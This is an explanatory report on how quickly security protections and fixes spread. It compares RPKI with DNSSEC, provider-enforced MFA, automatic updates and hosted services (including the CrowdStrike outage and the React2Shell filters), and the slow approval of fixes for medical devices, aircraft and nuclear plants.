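1. A regional registry such as APNIC certifies which organization holds a block of addresses.
2. The holder publishes a signed record naming the network that may announce the block.
3. Other networks download the records and compare each announcement with them. An announcement is valid if it matches a record, invalid if it conflicts with one, and unknown if there is no record for the block.
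4. A network that enforces RPKI rejects invalid routes. It still accepts unknown ones.

RPKI checks only the network at the origin of a route, so an attacker's forged path will pass if it appears to end at the rightful network. A newer standard, ASPA, addresses such paths, but only about 0.5% of networks had published an ASPA record at the start of 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

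Four of the five regional registries opened their RPKI services in January 2011, and the North American one followed in 2012.

| Date | Publishing | Rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | | "Negligible" |
| 2019–2020 | 12.6% of address blocks (2019) | About 10% of providers (2020) |
| May 2024 | Just over half of routes | |
| February 2026 | 60.3% of routes | 26.6% of measurement points |
| July 2026 | 65.6% of address blocks | |

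The word "negligible" comes from *Towards a Rigorous Methodology for Measuring Adoption of RPKI Route Validation* (2017), which bases it on operators' gossip. The next row comes from *SoK*. For 2024, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) used the public monitor run by NIST, the US standards agency. The February 2026 figures come from APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026), and the July count, by the network company Hurricane Electric, comes from Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*. All the publishing figures are for IPv4, the older and more widely used kind of address.

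Coverage can jump when one large country acts. According to the network-monitoring company Kentik, a surge of Chinese records in 2026 raised coverage in the Asia-Pacific region from 55% to 77% on NIST's monitor. Rejection varies widely by region. In February 2026 APNIC measured it at 61.3% in the North American registry's region, 35.3% in the region covering Europe and the Middle East, and 13.2% in its own region, the Asia-Pacific.

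### Why RPKI overtook DNSSEC

Publishing an RPKI record is cheap because the registry that allotted the addresses usually hosts the service. The holder can create the record on the registry's website without passing keys between companies. If signing cost the shop in the example $100 a year instead of $1,000, it would be worth the money once checking protected 5% of customers. RPKI also offers protection that nothing else fully provides against false routes, which can take a network offline even when nobody is trying to impersonate it.

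In 2011, a network that used RPKI to reject invalid routes would have cut its customers off from many legitimate sites. *RPKI is Coming of Age* (Chung, Aben and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 46 billion route announcements from 2011 to 2018. In one of its datasets, 49% of the announcements covered by an RPKI record in 2011 were invalid, many because the holder had filled in the record wrongly. From 2012 the registries improved their training and changed their websites to show holders which of their routes were invalid. By the end of 2018 the invalid share had fallen to between 2% and 5%.

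Address holders had little reason to correct a bad RPKI record as long as nobody acted on it. The Colombian company Telmex left more than 1,000 address blocks with the wrong network number for almost nine months in 2011 and 2012. Large networks later began to reject invalid routes, including AT&T and DE-CIX, which runs exchange points where many networks meet, in 2019. The share of invalid routes had already begun to fall in September 2018, as exchange points started to offer RPKI checks. RPKI coverage did not fall, so Chung and colleagues conclude that holders were correcting their records rather than deleting them. A network that carries traffic for other networks also protects them when it rejects a bad route, so a few such decisions can protect a whole country.

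Large adopters don't explain the whole difference, because DNSSEC had them too. The US provider Comcast was checking signatures for all its customers by January 2012, and Google's public resolver started in 2013, yet at the end of 2016 hardly anyone had signed a .com name. Today checking DNSSEC signatures is more common than signing names, while in RPKI publishing records is much more common than rejecting invalid routes. The ease of publishing therefore looks like the more important cause.

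Most networks still have a reason to hesitate before rejecting invalid routes. The Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* attributes more than 96% of the invalid address blocks in today's routing tables to configuration errors, so a network that starts rejecting them will mostly block honest mistakes, and its customers may lose access to the affected sites. APNIC recommends starting in a monitoring mode that blocks nothing, then rejecting some invalid routes, then all of them.

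### The case that DNSSEC was not worth it

*Calling time on DNSSEC?*, an essay by Geoff Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, argues that operators were right to hold back. Websites were already protected by TLS, the system behind the padlock in a browser. TLS uses the certificates that owners had to replace after Heartbleed. If a false DNS answer sends a customer to an attacker's machine, the attacker normally has no valid certificate, so the browser shows a warning. TLS also encrypts the connection, which DNSSEC does not. By 2024, TLS covered over 97% of web requests at one large hosting platform.

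TLS spread because the site that pays for it benefits at once, and the browser can check the certificate itself. With DNSSEC, the browser usually can't tell whether the resolver checked the signature, so it still needs the certificate. In the shop example, suppose certificates already prevent three-quarters of the $2,000 loss. Signing would then save at most $500 a year but cost $1,000, so the shop would lose money even if every resolver checked signatures, and better coordination would not help.

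The behavior of the largest companies supports Huston. The most heavily used domain names of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple were unsigned in 2024, although these companies are certainly able to complete four steps of paperwork. Huston argues that they don't sign because they fear an outage caused by DNSSEC more than an attack it would stop. CircleID's *Domain Security Report* (2026), an industry survey of the world's 2,000 largest companies, found that DNSSEC use had grown from 3% to only 11% in six years.

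Supporters of DNSSEC dispute parts of this. Wouters (2025), in *Against against DNS*, says Huston left errors uncorrected and a widely cited list of DNSSEC outages includes failures DNSSEC did not cause. TLS also depends partly on DNS, since companies that issue certificates often check a DNS record to confirm who controls a name. An attacker who can falsify that record may obtain a real certificate. Jantzen and Thomassen (2025), in *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation*, call low adoption an accessibility problem and want software to do the DNSSEC setup.

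Both explanations fit part of the evidence. Dutch owners signed in large numbers when signing was cheaper, so cost and effort do hold small owners back. That doesn't show that their signatures prevented much harm, and the large companies' refusal to sign suggests that the extra protection is small for ordinary websites. Huston's argument seems stronger for the web, so the 93% of names without DNSSEC shouldn't all be counted as institutional failures, since some of their owners judged correctly that they had a better defense.

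### MFA: slow until providers required it

The second proof in MFA can be a code sent to a phone, a tap on a phone prompt, or a small physical key. A thief who has only the password can't log in. Codes and prompts are weaker against a fake login page, because a victim may type in the code and the attacker can use it within seconds. A physical key responds only to the real site's address, so the attacker gets nothing usable from a fake page.

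In 2019 Google and university researchers published tests of multi-factor authentication (MFA) methods on Google accounts. Codes sent by text message stopped all the automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Phone prompts stopped 99% of bulk phishing and 90% of targeted attacks, and security keys stopped every attack in the study. Meyer, Romero and colleagues at Microsoft estimated in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) that MFA cut the risk of a takeover by 99.2%, and by 98.6% when the password had already leaked. They did not assign MFA at random, and people who turn it on may be more careful in other ways.

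Companies have been able to buy login tokens since the 1980s, and large websites began offering MFA free around 2011. Few adopted it, likely because the extra step is a nuisance at many logins and most people never expect their accounts to be taken over. DNSSEC's circular problem can't explain the low uptake, because nobody has to wait for others to adopt MFA before using it.

| Provider | While MFA was optional | After the provider stepped in |
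|---|---|---|
| Google | Under 10% of active accounts in January 2018, seven years after launch | Enrolled over 150 million accounts automatically from 2021; takeovers among them fell by half |
| GitHub | 16.5% of active users in May 2022, almost nine years after launch | About 95% of the code contributors it told to enroll in 2023 did so |
| Microsoft | 22% of business customers of its login service in December 2021 | Organizations with MFA on by default had 80% fewer takeovers than customers overall |

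The companies reported all of these figures themselves. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, gave each selected contributor 45 days to enroll and then blocked access until they did. It chose people whose code mattered most to others, so the 95% does not describe all its users. Still, GitHub reached a higher adoption rate in about a year of requiring enrollment than in nearly nine years of encouraging it, and no government ordered it to do so.

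Google's result is probably the better guide to what MFA achieves across ordinary users, because Google's users did not volunteer for it. Takeovers fell by half, a large drop but far from 99%. The drop may have been smaller because Google was already asking for extra proof when a login looked suspicious.

Use of multi-factor authentication (MFA) among business users is rising slowly. Okta, which sells login systems to companies, reported that 64% of its customers' workforce users had MFA in January 2023, 66% a year later and 70% in January 2025. Firms that buy such a system are probably ahead of the average.

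A provider can require MFA only for its own logins. In October 2024, Microsoft began requiring it for anyone signing in to the administration pages of its Azure cloud service. That requirement doesn't cover clinic staff who connect from home through an old server the clinic runs itself. Someone at the clinic still has to decide to add MFA there, pay for it and set it up.

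## Automatic updates and cloud hosting: fixes that do not wait for the customer

The companies that made MFA compulsory could do so because they ran the login pages. A vendor that can remotely update its customers' copies of a program, or that runs the program for them, can likewise install a patch without waiting for each customer to read an alert and find time to act on it. The customer approves updates once, in advance, and the vendor then installs them.

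### How an automatic update works

1. The vendor builds the new version and signs it with a private key. The customer's machine checks the signature and refuses any package that someone else has made or altered.
2. The vendor sends the package to a small share of machines, often starting with its own. Engineers call this first group the canary.
3. The vendor watches those machines for crashes and other faults.
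4. If nothing goes wrong, the vendor releases the package to larger and larger groups, called rings. If something does, it stops and restores the old version.
5. The program or the whole machine restarts. Until then the old code may still be running, so a browser left open for three weeks can have the patch on disk and still be vulnerable.

Releasing in stages limits the damage from a bad update but delays a good one. Suppose a vendor's software runs on 10 million machines, and the vendor sends an update to 1% of them a day before the rest. If the update crashes every machine it reaches, 100,000 machines fail instead of 10 million. If it works, the other 9.9 million stay exposed for an extra day.

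With cloud hosting, the program runs on the provider's computers and customers use it over the internet. The provider can update its servers a few at a time while the others keep working. The provider should also know where every copy of the program is. After Log4Shell, finding the copies of the vulnerable software was the hardest step for many organizations.

### How much faster automatic updates are

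In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Nappa, Johnson and colleagues tracked patches for 1,593 flaws in ten Windows programs on 8.4 million computers over five years ending in 2012. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, so their results include unpatched machines.

| Program | How updates arrived | Days to patch half the machines | Days to patch 90% | Updates that reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Automatically from the first version | 15 | 246 | 93% |
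| Firefox | Mostly by user action, silently from 2012 | 36 | 179 | 39% |
| Word | Through Microsoft Update | 79 | 799 | 50% |
| Safari | By a prompt to the user | 123 | 651 | 23% |
| Flash | Mostly by user action, silently from 2012 | 247 | 689 | 5% |

Each time is the median for only the updates that reached that mark. Firefox appears faster than Chrome at 90% only because most Firefox updates never reached 90% and are therefore left out of the median.

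Chrome's users may differ from Flash's, so a fairer test compares silent and manual updates of the same program. Silent updates reached half of Firefox machines in 20 days, while manual updates took 26. For Adobe Reader the figures were 62 and 97 days, and for Flash 107 and 158. The median time to update was about a quarter to a third shorter with silent updates, a useful gain but much smaller than the gap between Chrome and Flash. Chrome's users could not turn off its updates, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

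An earlier study found that 97% of Chrome browsers had a new version within 21 days, but it counted only browsers in use, whereas Nappa and colleagues counted every copy on the disk, including forgotten ones. A browser nobody opens is less exposed, but Nappa's team also built two attacks that work through old copies of a program.

In a study of 300 million Windows Update users, 80% received a new patch within 24 hours. The study excluded machines whose owners had switched the service off. Fewer than 5% of users had all earlier patches before Microsoft turned automatic updates on by default, and 90% did afterwards. All these figures are more than a decade old, and other browsers have since copied Chrome's approach, so the gaps between programs are probably smaller now.

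### Hosted and customer-run versions of the same product

On March 2, 2021, Microsoft patched four flaws in Exchange, its email server software, that attackers were already exploiting. About 400,000 customer-run servers needed the patch. Vumetric's *Microsoft* (2021) reports that just over 100,000 were still unpatched a week later, and about 30,000 after three weeks.

That was fast for customer-run software. Duo's *Too Many Exchange Servers Remain Unpatched* reported that a year earlier, only about 17% of Exchange servers had the patch for a different flaw six weeks after its release. That flaw was less urgent because attackers needed a stolen account to use it. In 2021 the attacks were in the news. According to The Record's *Microsoft*, Microsoft had also updated its antivirus program to protect unpatched servers automatically, and the 92% of servers it counted as safe included some with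 only a temporary protection.

The patch came too late for many owners. At the end of March, Shadowserver (2021), a nonprofit that scans the internet for compromised machines, found back doors at 34,647 addresses. Its search included servers that had been patched since the attack.

Owners of servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, had even less time in July 2025. Attacks were already under way when Microsoft published its first guidance on July 19, before a full patch was available. The patch for the 2016 version came on July 21. According to Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025), owners also had to replace their servers' cryptographic keys, because attackers who had stolen the keys could keep using them after the patch.

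The hosted versions of both products were never vulnerable to these flaws, as Schneier (2021) notes for Exchange Online in *Four Microsoft Exchange Zero-Days Exploited by China* and Microsoft confirmed for SharePoint Online. Hosted customers were better off, but neither case is evidence that Microsoft patches its own servers faster than customers patch theirs.

MongoDB, a widely used database, allows a better comparison, because one flaw affected both the hosted service, Atlas, and the version customers run themselves.

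| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 12, 2025 | MongoDB's engineers find the flaw |
| December 18 | MongoDB finishes patching Atlas |
| December 19 | MongoDB publishes the flaw |
| December 23 | MongoDB posts update instructions on its user forum |
| December 26 | Someone publishes a working exploit |
| December 29 | Researchers confirm real attacks |

Sysdesign-wiki's *MongoDB Server Security Update, December 2025* (2025) gives the first date, and Rapid7's *MongoBleed CVE-2025-14847* (2025) gives the last two. MongoDB says it patched hundreds of thousands of hosted databases within days. All of them were safe eight days before the exploit appeared. Customers who ran their own servers had a week to patch if they first heard of the flaw on December 19, or three days, over Christmas, if they relied on the forum. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that CISA gave US federal agencies until January 19,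 three weeks after the attacks were confirmed.

Atlas had an advantage partly because MongoDB controlled the timing and patched its own fleet before telling the public, much as Google and Cloudflare had patched Heartbleed before it was announced. This order is defensible, because publishing earlier would have exposed hosted customers without helping those who ran their own servers to patch faster. The dates show how much time each group had, but not how many customer-run servers had been patched when the attacks began.

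### Filtering attacks before customers patch

A provider can sometimes protect a customer's program without changing it. Cloudflare, for example, passes visitors' requests on to its customers' websites and can use a web application firewall to block requests that look like a known attack.

On November 29, 2025, a researcher reported a flaw in React, a free toolkit for building websites. The flaw let anyone take over a vulnerable server with a single crafted request. The React team had a fix by December 1 and worked with hosting companies before publishing it on December 3 (React, 2025). Cloudflare already had a rule blocking the attack live on December 2 (*WAF Release*, 2025). Vercel, which maintains Next.js, a popular framework built on React, says every major hosting platform had some protection by the time the flaw was announced.

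The early start mattered because attacks began within hours. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that 582 million requests had matched its rules by December 11. Many came from scanning tools, some run by security companies, so the number of real attacks was smaller. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* reports that the company blocked more than 6 million attempts against sites still running vulnerable versions of Next.js.

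These filters have to recognize an attack from its text, without running it, so attackers can try to disguise the text. Vercel offered $50,000 for each new way around its filter. The 116 researchers who took part found 20. Vercel paid out $1 million and updated the filter 20 times in 48 hours. The company says AI models were surprisingly useful for reproducing the reports and turning them into tests.

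Vercel also added a second defense inside the running application to block the step that lets an attacker's code run. This defense covers 96% of the company's traffic and records attacks that get past the filter. From those records, Vercel concludes that the filter is highly effective, but it does not say how many attacks got through.

Work on the React filter also caused an outage at Cloudflare. Its firewall read only the first 128 kilobytes of a request, and on December 5 engineers began raising the limit to one megabyte, the most that Next.js accepts by default. They released that change gradually, but an internal testing tool could not handle the new limit, so they switched the tool off through a separate system that sends changes to every server within seconds. Switching it off triggered an old bug, and for about 25 minutes Cloudflare returned errors to customers who accounted for 28%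 of its web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

React told users not to depend on hosting companies' filters, and Vercel wrote that such protections "only buy time". A filter also does not protect a site whose traffic does not pass through the provider. When the React team and Vercel disclosed more flaws in May 2026, some of Cloudflare's older rules already gave partial protection, but Cloudflare still urged customers to update immediately (*WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities*, 2026).

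### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike has about 29,000 customers, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*.

CrowdStrike updates Falcon by occasionally releasing new versions of the software and frequently sending small data files that describe new attack techniques. On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, it sent one of these files to Windows machines around the world.

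The patterns in the file could test up to 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never read it. One of the two new patterns required a particular value there, which made the software read past the end of its list and crash Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company's checking tool had approved the file because it was designed for 21 inputs.

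CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had by then affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of those in use. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Repairs took much longer than the file took to spread, because many machines crashed again at each restart before they could download the corrected file, and staff had to fix them by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of the usual number of machines were back online by July 24 and about 99% by July 29, ten days after the faulty file went out.

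CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own machines, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that the release of data files lacked this step. The version setting did not control data files either, so a customer who stayed a version behind could still receive the July 19 file.

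If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike would probably have noticed quickly, since the crashes started almost at once. But a brief trial like this would miss a fault that appears only after a week of use.

CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch and made the software check the length of its list before reading from it. New data files now go to a canary group and then to successive rings, with a wait after each. Customers can also choose when and where to install them.

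The CrowdStrike outage is the strongest evidence that installing updates quickly can be risky. One faulty security update disabled roughly 40 times as many machines as WannaCry, the kind of attack such updates are meant to prevent. The crash was easier to recover from, since deleting one bad file was usually enough, whereas WannaCry encrypted files. The outage still helps explain why some administrators test updates before installing them.

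A staged release over several hours would probably have prevented most of the damage and would still be far faster than the medians of 43 and 87 days for known exploited flaws, so the incident is not a reason for customers to go back to waiting weeks for patches. Cloudflare's outage 17 months later had a similar cause. Both companies released software gradually but sent some urgent settings or data everywhere at once.

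### Machines that automatic fixes miss

Many devices have no working way to receive updates, which is probably why so many printers and cameras stayed vulnerable to Heartbleed. Some equipment is kept off the internet on purpose, and makers of medical devices may have to validate an update before releasing it. A program's updater can also miss old copies of the program elsewhere on the computer. Nappa and colleagues found that half of the Flash plugin users in their data also had another Adobe program with its own copy of Flash.

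Companies often turn off automatic updates because an update can break other software they depend on. Dumitraș (2015) describes a conflict between patching quickly, which gives attackers less time, and keeping systems reliable. CrowdStrike's new controls better protect customers against a faulty file, but a customer who uses them to delay every file will also get the good ones later.

Vendors usually don't fix products they no longer support. Microsoft listed SharePoint 2010 and 2013 among the affected versions in 2025 but released patches only for 2016 and later. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MongoDB security advisory (AV25-862)* (2025) lists every release of MongoDB 3.6, 4.0 and 4.2 as vulnerable, but MongoDB offered patched builds only for version 4.4 and later. Users of the older versions had to upgrade, which can mean testing or rewriting the programs that use the database.

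Hosting also makes many customers depend on one provider's security. In 2023, intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email in Exchange Online accounts at 22 organizations. None of them could have prevented it by patching, because the weakness was in Microsoft's systems. A small clinic is probably still safer with hosted email than with a server that a contractor updates once a month. But if the provider fails, the clinic loses its email at the same time as thousands of other customers and can do little except wait.

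## Medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants: updates that need approval

A browser maker can send an update to 1% of its users first and withdraw it if their machines crash, but a faulty pacemaker update could kill someone. Makers of medical devices, aircraft and nuclear safety equipment therefore have to test a change thoroughly before anyone depends on it (validation), and sometimes a regulator must also approve it. For most medical patches, the regulator causes less of the delay than many people assume.

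### Medical devices: what the FDA asks for

According to a fact sheet from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), makers of medical devices can always update a device for security, and the agency usually doesn't need to review changes made only for that purpose. The maker, not the FDA, has to validate the new software. Many people believe that a security patch needs new FDA clearance, and the fact sheet lists a version of this belief as a myth.

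The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) sorts vulnerabilities by their risk to patients. If an intruder could read records in a blood analyzer's database but not change them, the risk of injury is "controlled", and the maker can release a fix without telling the agency in advance. If an intruder could reprogram a defibrillator, the risk is "uncontrolled", and the maker has to fix the flaw as quickly as possible and normally has to report it.

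The FDA does not intend to enforce that reporting duty if the maker meets four conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the flaw.
- It warns customers within 30 days and tells them how to protect themselves in the meantime.
- It distributes a validated fix within 60 days.
- It belongs to a group that shares information about such flaws.

The 60-day limit is therefore a condition for skipping a report, not a general legal deadline. It covers only the time until the maker distributes the fix, and a hospital may install it much later.

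Some security changes do need review. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA's examples of changes that may need a new submission include different encryption or login methods, new ways of connecting, and a new update mechanism. An old device without encryption probably needs this kind of change, so the worst-protected designs may also be the slowest to get through approval.

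### A three-minute update for heart implants

In August 2016, researchers reported that attackers could tamper with heart implants made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott bought a few months later. The implants communicate by radio so that doctors can adjust them without surgery.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | Researchers publish their concerns |
| January 2017 | St. Jude patches the bedside transmitters automatically |
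| August 2017 | Abbott releases the pacemaker update |
| April 2018 | The FDA approves the defibrillator update |
| September 2019 | About 25% of Abbott's active heart implants have the update |

The pacemaker fix took roughly a year, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. Mulero (2018), in *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*, gives April 11 as the approval date for the defibrillator update, and Abbott announced it six days later. Installation was the slowest stage. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports that doctors had updated about 406,000 implants in two years, although each update takes about three minutes. (New implants already came with the protection. If Abbott's count of active devices includes them, more than a quarter of patients were protected.)

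The transmitter could update itself at home, but patients had to visit a clinic to have the implant updated. During the three-minute update, a defibrillator can't deliver a shock, and the implant paces the heart at a fixed 67 beats a minute. Fornell (2017) relays advice that patients who depend on their pacemakers get the update in a facility with temporary pacing equipment at hand. For the defibrillators, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2018) reports that the FDA recommended the update at the next regular visit or when appropriate, depending on what the patient and doctor preferred.

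In terms of the six stages, the fix spent most of its time waiting for approval from doctors and patients rather than from the FDA. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients got the update at their next clinic visit. The other three-quarters evidently saw their clinic and left without it, so waiting for appointments doesn't explain most of the delay. BioSpace reports that doctors had instructions to discuss the risks and benefits with each patient, so many probably decided that the small risk from the update outweighed the risk of an attack nobody had seen.

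### Makers, hospitals and devices that outlive their software

Other fixes took the manufacturer longer to release. Medtronic disclosed flaws in the radio link of its heart implants in March 2019 (Medtronic, 2019), released an update for some models in June 2020 and released the last update in April 2021. A manufacturer has to adapt and validate a fix for each model in a device family, and regulators in other countries may have to approve it separately.

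Hospital staff have to update each machine when no patient needs it. Suppose a hospital has 800 infusion pumps, and a technician needs 20 minutes to find, update and test each one. The job would take about 267 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work for one person. Hospitals may patch equipment themselves, but the FDA recommends that they work closely with the maker, because a change to the computer inside a scanner can affect how the scanner works. Federal notices about vulnerabilities can also be hard to understand, according to groups representing health care providers and patients that spoke to GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

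Updates to medical devices used to be even harder to deliver. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* examined 523 recalls caused by software between 2002 and 2010. Only 13 mentioned an update that customers could get online. In most of the highest-risk recalls, the maker sent someone to fix the device or had it shipped back.

Some medical devices cannot be patched. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) reports that 11 models of Medtronic insulin pump were recalled in June 2019 because no update could remove a security flaw. Patients had to keep the pumps under their control until replacements arrived. Later that year, the FDA warned of flaws in IPnet, networking software that many medical devices still used after its original vendor had stopped supporting it. Phil Englert of Health-ISAC, which shares security information among health organizations, told HealthTech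 (2026) that hospitals should make security part of their replacement planning. That is sensible, but the fix then depends on the equipment budget, and a hospital may keep a scanner for ten years or more.

### Section 524B and the equipment it misses

Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Under this section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, a company that wants to sell such a device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. It must provide patches on a regular cycle, and "as soon as possible" for critical flaws. It must also supply a list of the device's software components. After Log4Shell, such a list could have saved hospitals from asking each vendor whether its product contained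 Log4j.

The section sets no deadline in days for patches and no minimum period for supporting a device, and it doesn't require hospitals to install anything. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that the requirements don't apply to applications submitted before March 29, 2023. An older device comes under them only when its maker changes it in a way that needs a new review. The law leaves the FDA's other powers over older devices intact. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the FDA's latest guidance on preparing applications, also from 2026, is not binding.

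Section 524B therefore helps mainly with stage 2, creating a fix, and mainly for newer devices. If hospitals keep equipment for ten to fifteen years, much of what they use in the early 2030s will still predate the law.

### Aircraft: why a small change needs so many tests

Aircraft makers usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 industry standard, to show regulators that their software is safe. The standard sorts software into levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Makers have to meet 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could cause a crash, and 26 for Level D software, whose failure could cause only a minor problem.

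For Level A, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test of that code. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software raises panels on the wings to slow the aircraft after landing, but only if the aircraft is on the ground, its wheels are turning and the pilot has armed the system. Four tests are enough, one with all three conditions true and three that each make a different condition false. If engineers add a fourth condition, they need a fifth test and must rerun the first four with a value for the new condition.

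The Heartbleed patch added a check on the length of a message. In a flight computer, the same few lines would need a written requirement, a review and tests of both outcomes of the check. Engineers would also have to examine what else the change could affect. For example, the check takes time to run, so another function sharing the processor might miss its deadline. Designers can limit this work by giving each function its own memory and fixed time slots. Engineers can then show that a change in the entertainment system can't affect the flight controls, and retest much less.

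A second standard, DO-326A (2014), covers deliberate attacks. The maker identifies what an attacker could reach, judges how badly an attack could affect the flight, and shows that the protections are good enough. European regulators have included the standard in their rules for new aircraft designs since 2021. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long set such requirements one aircraft type at a time, and in August 2024 it proposed general rules.

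The two standards imply different approaches to software once an aircraft is in service. For safety, it is usually best to leave correct software alone, because it doesn't wear out. But attackers keep learning, so software that was secure on the first flight may be vulnerable ten years later, and each security fix requires new safety evidence.

### The 737 MAX: 18 months from "complete" to approved

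The best-documented recent fix to flight software corrected a safety fault rather than a security flaw. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, after a control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 16, 2019 | Boeing says the corrected software is complete |
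| June 2019 | FAA pilots find another dangerous fault in a simulator |
| Mid-2020 | The FAA carries out certification flights |
| November 18, 2020 | The FAA approves the changes and lifts the grounding |
| December 29, 2020 | American Airlines resumes US passenger flights |

Approval took 18 months, and the first US airline was flying passengers about six weeks later, after installing the software, completing other maintenance and training its pilots. Some of the 18 months went into making the software a working defense, which it was not yet when Boeing called it complete in May 2019. The FAA's simulator test showed that a failing chip could also push the nose down, and Boeing redesigned the system so that the aircraft's two flight computers would check each other. This case was exceptional and received much more scrutiny than an ordinary update.

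### ADS-B: ten years to equip a fleet

ADS-B is a tracking system in which each aircraft works out its position by satellite and broadcasts it about once a second. Air traffic controllers get position updates more often than they do from radar, and other pilots can receive them too. In May 2010, the FAA issued a rule giving owners until January 1, 2020, to install a transmitter if they wanted to fly in the busiest US airspace.

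The long notice let airlines do the work during planned maintenance and gave the FAA's contractor time to finish the main network of ground stations, which took until 2014. Owners of small aircraft had good reason to wait, because equipment was getting cheaper and they gained little by installing it early. In 2016 the FAA offered 20,000 of them a $500 rebate. The FAA kept the 2020 deadline but had already given airlines with older satellite receivers until the end of 2024 to meet the full accuracy requirements.

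A slow rollout can also lock in an old design. ADS-B messages are neither encrypted nor signed, so a receiver can't distinguish a real aircraft's signal from a fake one. In 2012, researchers showed publicly how an attacker could use this weakness to make nonexistent aircraft appear. Most owners hadn't bought a transmitter by then, but the FAA had already chosen the message format, and changing it would have required new standards, new certified equipment and probably a later deadline. Controllers can still compare ADS-B with radar, which limits the danger. Installing a secure replacement would depend on the same shops and maintenance schedules.

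### Nuclear plants: the same error in every channel

A reactor protection system watches readings such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if they leave the safe range. Many plants use four separate channels, any two of which can trigger a shutdown. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the others. The shutdown fails only if at least three channels fail together, and the chance of that is about

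4 × (1/1,000)³ = 4 in a billion.

Suppose all four channels run the same program, and an error in it blocks the shutdown once in 10,000 demands. All four would then fail together, so the chance of failure is about 1 in 10,000, or 25,000 times higher than before. Adding more channels with the same program would not help. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is the main reason the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was slow to license digital protection systems. Its 1993 policy required plants to analyze such failures and, where one could be dangerous, to provide a backup that would not fail in the same way.

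Oconee, a three-reactor plant in South Carolina, was the first in the United States to convert both its reactor protection and emergency cooling controls to a fully digital system. Its owner, Duke Energy, wanted to replace aging analog equipment.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2000 | The NRC approves the basic digital platform, Teleperm XS, which European plants already use |
| February 2005 | Duke applies to install it at Oconee, and later withdraws the application |
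| January 2008 | Duke applies again |
| January 2010 | The NRC approves |
| 2011 | The first reactor runs with the new system |
| 2012–2013 | Duke converts the other two |

The first reactor got its new system six years after Duke's first application and 11 years after the NRC approved the platform. The successful review took two years. One difficulty was that Oconee's channels exchanged readings, so Duke had to show that a faulty channel couldn't disable the rest. Installation then took until 2013, because a plant can replace this equipment only when a reactor is shut down for refueling, roughly every 18 to 24 months.

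Britain's Sizewell B reactor started up in 1995 with a computer-based protection system and a separate backup without software, so the technology was not the obstacle. Sizewell B was a new plant, though, and fitting such a system into an old one is harder. US utilities also had less reason to try after watching Duke's first application fail.

The NRC has since changed its process. In 2018 it clarified when plants could install digital equipment in less critical systems without prior approval. The same year it created a faster route that lets it approve a protection system based on its design and the maker's development process, before final factory testing, and leave later checks to inspectors. The Waterford plant in Louisiana used that route to replace one part of its protection system, applying in July 2020 and receiving approval in August 2021. That took about 13 months, compared with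 24 for Oconee's second application, although Waterford's change was smaller. In 2023 the commissioners allowed plants to use risk analysis to justify other protections against common-cause failure where the old policy would have called for a separate backup.

### The case for going slowly

Defenders of slow approval point out that every update carries some risk, while an attack may never come. If a faulty update kills a patient or crashes an aircraft, restoring the old version doesn't undo the harm. While an update awaits approval, a hospital can disconnect the device from its network, and a reactor has backup systems. Under the FDA's guidance, temporary protections likewise should not create more risk than the flaw itself.

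Faulty changes have killed people. In May 2015 an Airbus A400M military transport crashed on a test flight in Spain, killing four of the six people aboard. According to reports of the investigation, someone had accidentally erased engine calibration data while installing software, and three of the four engines could not be controlled normally after takeoff. Boeing's MCAS flight-control software also shows the risk of approving changes quickly. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the tail without fully redoing the safety analysis.

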